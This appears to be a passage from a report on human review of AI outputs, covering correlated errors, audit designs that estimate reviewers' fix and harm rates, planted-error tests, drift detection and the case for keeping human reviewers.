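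Errors are often not independent. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated when they predicted future events and social science results. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. If the first person shares half of the AI's mistakes on yes-or-no questions, the tree accepts that half at the first step, and no second person reviews them.

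The benefit of a second person depends heavily on that person's skill. Weak first judges did 17 points better than with AI advice when a strong performer broke the ties, but results were one to three points worse than with advice when a weak performer broke them. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest that junior staff make the first judgment and scarce experts settle the disagreements. The test for expert information used on chest X-rays could help an organisation choose those experts.

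The tree works only where it is clear whether two answers match. Two people's translations of a page, for example, will nearly always differ, even if both are good. The first person also has to work without the AI's draft, so the organisation gives up the time that editing a draft would save.

### Measuring correction in service

To find out whether correction is working, an organisation has to keep both the model's raw output and the corrected version. A checker then compares random samples of both with the source material, without knowing which version came from the model. If the software overwrites the raw output, nobody can later tell whether a correction fixed an error or introduced one.

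Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 outputs in a month and change 600 of them. The checker examines 200 of the changed outputs and 500 of the unchanged ones, then scales up the results:

| Outputs | Share of the sample | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from wrong to right | 45% | 270 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 25% | 150 |
| Changed but still wrong | 10% | 60 |
| Changed from one right version to another | 20% | 120 |
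| Unchanged and wrong | 2% | 188 |
| Unchanged and right | 98% | 9,212 |

The model made about 518 errors, and reviewers fixed 270 of them, a fix rate of 52%. They also introduced errors into 150 of about 9,482 correct outputs, a harm rate of 1.6%. The net gain was 120 correct outputs.

That net gain depends only on the changed outputs, so an organisation that only wants to know whether review raises accuracy doesn't need to check the unchanged ones. It needs a sample of unchanged outputs to estimate the fix rate, and that estimate is less precise. Finding ten errors in a sample of 500 is consistent with a true error rate of about 1% to 3.6%, so the fix rate could be between 40% and 64% even if the other figures were exact.

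If some outputs bypass review, the checker has to sample those too. Mirrokni and colleagues point out that a routing system gets feedback only on the outputs it sends to an editor, so the errors it misses go undetected in normal use.

When errors are rare, planting known ones is a quicker way to estimate the fix rate. If reviewers correct 30 of 50 planted errors, the fix rate is about 60%, with a plausible range of 45% to 74%. Adding outputs already known to be right also gives the harm rate. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, since a reviewer who spots spelling mistakes may still overlook a missing "not". Someone also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before the outputs reach a customer or patient. Planting many errors can make reviewers more alert than usual, which would inflate the estimate.

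A team can measure noise by having two people separately correct the same raw outputs. For numerical forecasts, half the average squared difference between their adjustments estimates the variance of the noise, provided both people have the same information. Suppose two receptionists adjust the same forecasts of visits to a clinic, and the average squared difference is 450, so the noise variance is 225. If each receptionist's adjustments have a total variance of 325, only 100 of that is information. That is less than the noise, so the adjustments make the forecasts worse.

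Double correction can also give a rough fix rate without an answer key. Suppose one reviewer repairs 30 errors, another repairs 24, and 18 of these are the same. The first reviewer caught 18 of the second's 24, or 75%, which suggests there were about 40 errors in all. The estimated fix rate is too high if some errors are hard for everyone to see, because both reviewers will miss them.

Reviewers can also be shown the results of these checks. In the fact-checking experiment, people used the AI too little mainly because they overestimated their own judgment, so showing reviewers their own record may help more than giving them further evidence of the AI's accuracy. In a hiring experiment described in the special-issue introduction, feedback on managers' own performance raised the share who delegated to an algorithm from 34% to 50%. When errors are rare, though, the feedback should focus on the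 errors reviewers missed, because constant confirmation can teach them to expect no errors.

### Reasons to keep a reviewer who does not raise average accuracy

An organisation may want to keep a reviewer to catch rare, severe errors. In the routing example, reviewing all 10,000 outputs lost 80 correct ones. Now suppose that ten of the model's 500 errors each do as much damage as 100 ordinary ones. If reviewers fix six of the ten, reviewing everything prevents as much damage as avoiding 514 ordinary errors would. Even if they fix only a third, about the share that the doctors caught in AI-drafted messages, it prevents as much damage as avoiding almost 250.

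This argument assumes that reviewers' mistakes are mild. If 2% of the errors they introduce are severe, the same share as for the model, they add between seven and eight severe errors while removing six. An organisation that knows which errors are dangerous may do better with a narrow check, for example of drug names and doses, that leaves the rest of the draft unchanged. Error highlighting might help with such a check, since it helped translators catch a larger share of planted critical errors.

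Accountability is another reason to keep people involved, since Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can bear legal and ethical responsibility for a decision. That is a strong argument for having someone answer for the system, but a weaker one for having a person edit every output. A manager who chooses the model, sets the threshold for review and reads the audits may have more real control than someone approving hundreds of drafts a day. The case for individual review is stronger when a decision affects someone's liberty or medical treatment, because that person may need someone who can listen to an objection and change the outcome. The special-issue introduction also describes a case in which giving investors the final say over an automated adviser's recommendations had very little financial cost compared with full automation.

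Reviewers might also notice model drift, in which a model starts to perform worse, perhaps because a supplier has updated it or customers have begun asking about a new product. But the number of edits is an unreliable warning, because workers in the experiment by Kong and colleagues treated a strong model and a much weaker one almost identically. A random audit is more dependable. If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the expected number of errors in a monthly sample of 500 rises from 10 to 20. An alarm set at 17 errors would detect the change in the first month about four times in five, and would go off by chance in about one in 40 normal months. Reviewers are still useful for noticing new kinds of failure that the auditors haven't thought to look for.

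A human reviewer can also make people more willing to use an AI's output. In a field experiment at a financial firm, also described in the special-issue introduction, involving a human adviser made clients more likely to take AI-based advice, especially on riskier investments. Clients trusted the advice more, and the researchers judged that they were better off as a result. The adviser did not lower the quality of the advice, and the benefit did not come from clients believing that the adviser improved it. The benefit does depend on the advice being good, since a reassuring adviser could just as easily lead clients to accept bad advice.

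The main objection to all these reasons is that a nominal check gives false assurance. Noti and Chen cite a large body of evidence that people are poor at recognising when an algorithm is wrong, which is what a reviewer has to do. A better model may make reviewers less careful. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the writer Ethan Mollick on an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. In Mollick's account, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none.

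False assurance does the most damage when it affects other decisions. Suppose a hospital could buy a model that makes errors in 2% of its drafts, but chooses a cheaper one with errors in 4% because doctors will check the results. If the doctors fix 40% of the errors and introduce no new ones, 2.4% of the final drafts are still wrong. That is more than the better model would have gotten wrong without review, and the hospital has also paid for the doctors' time.
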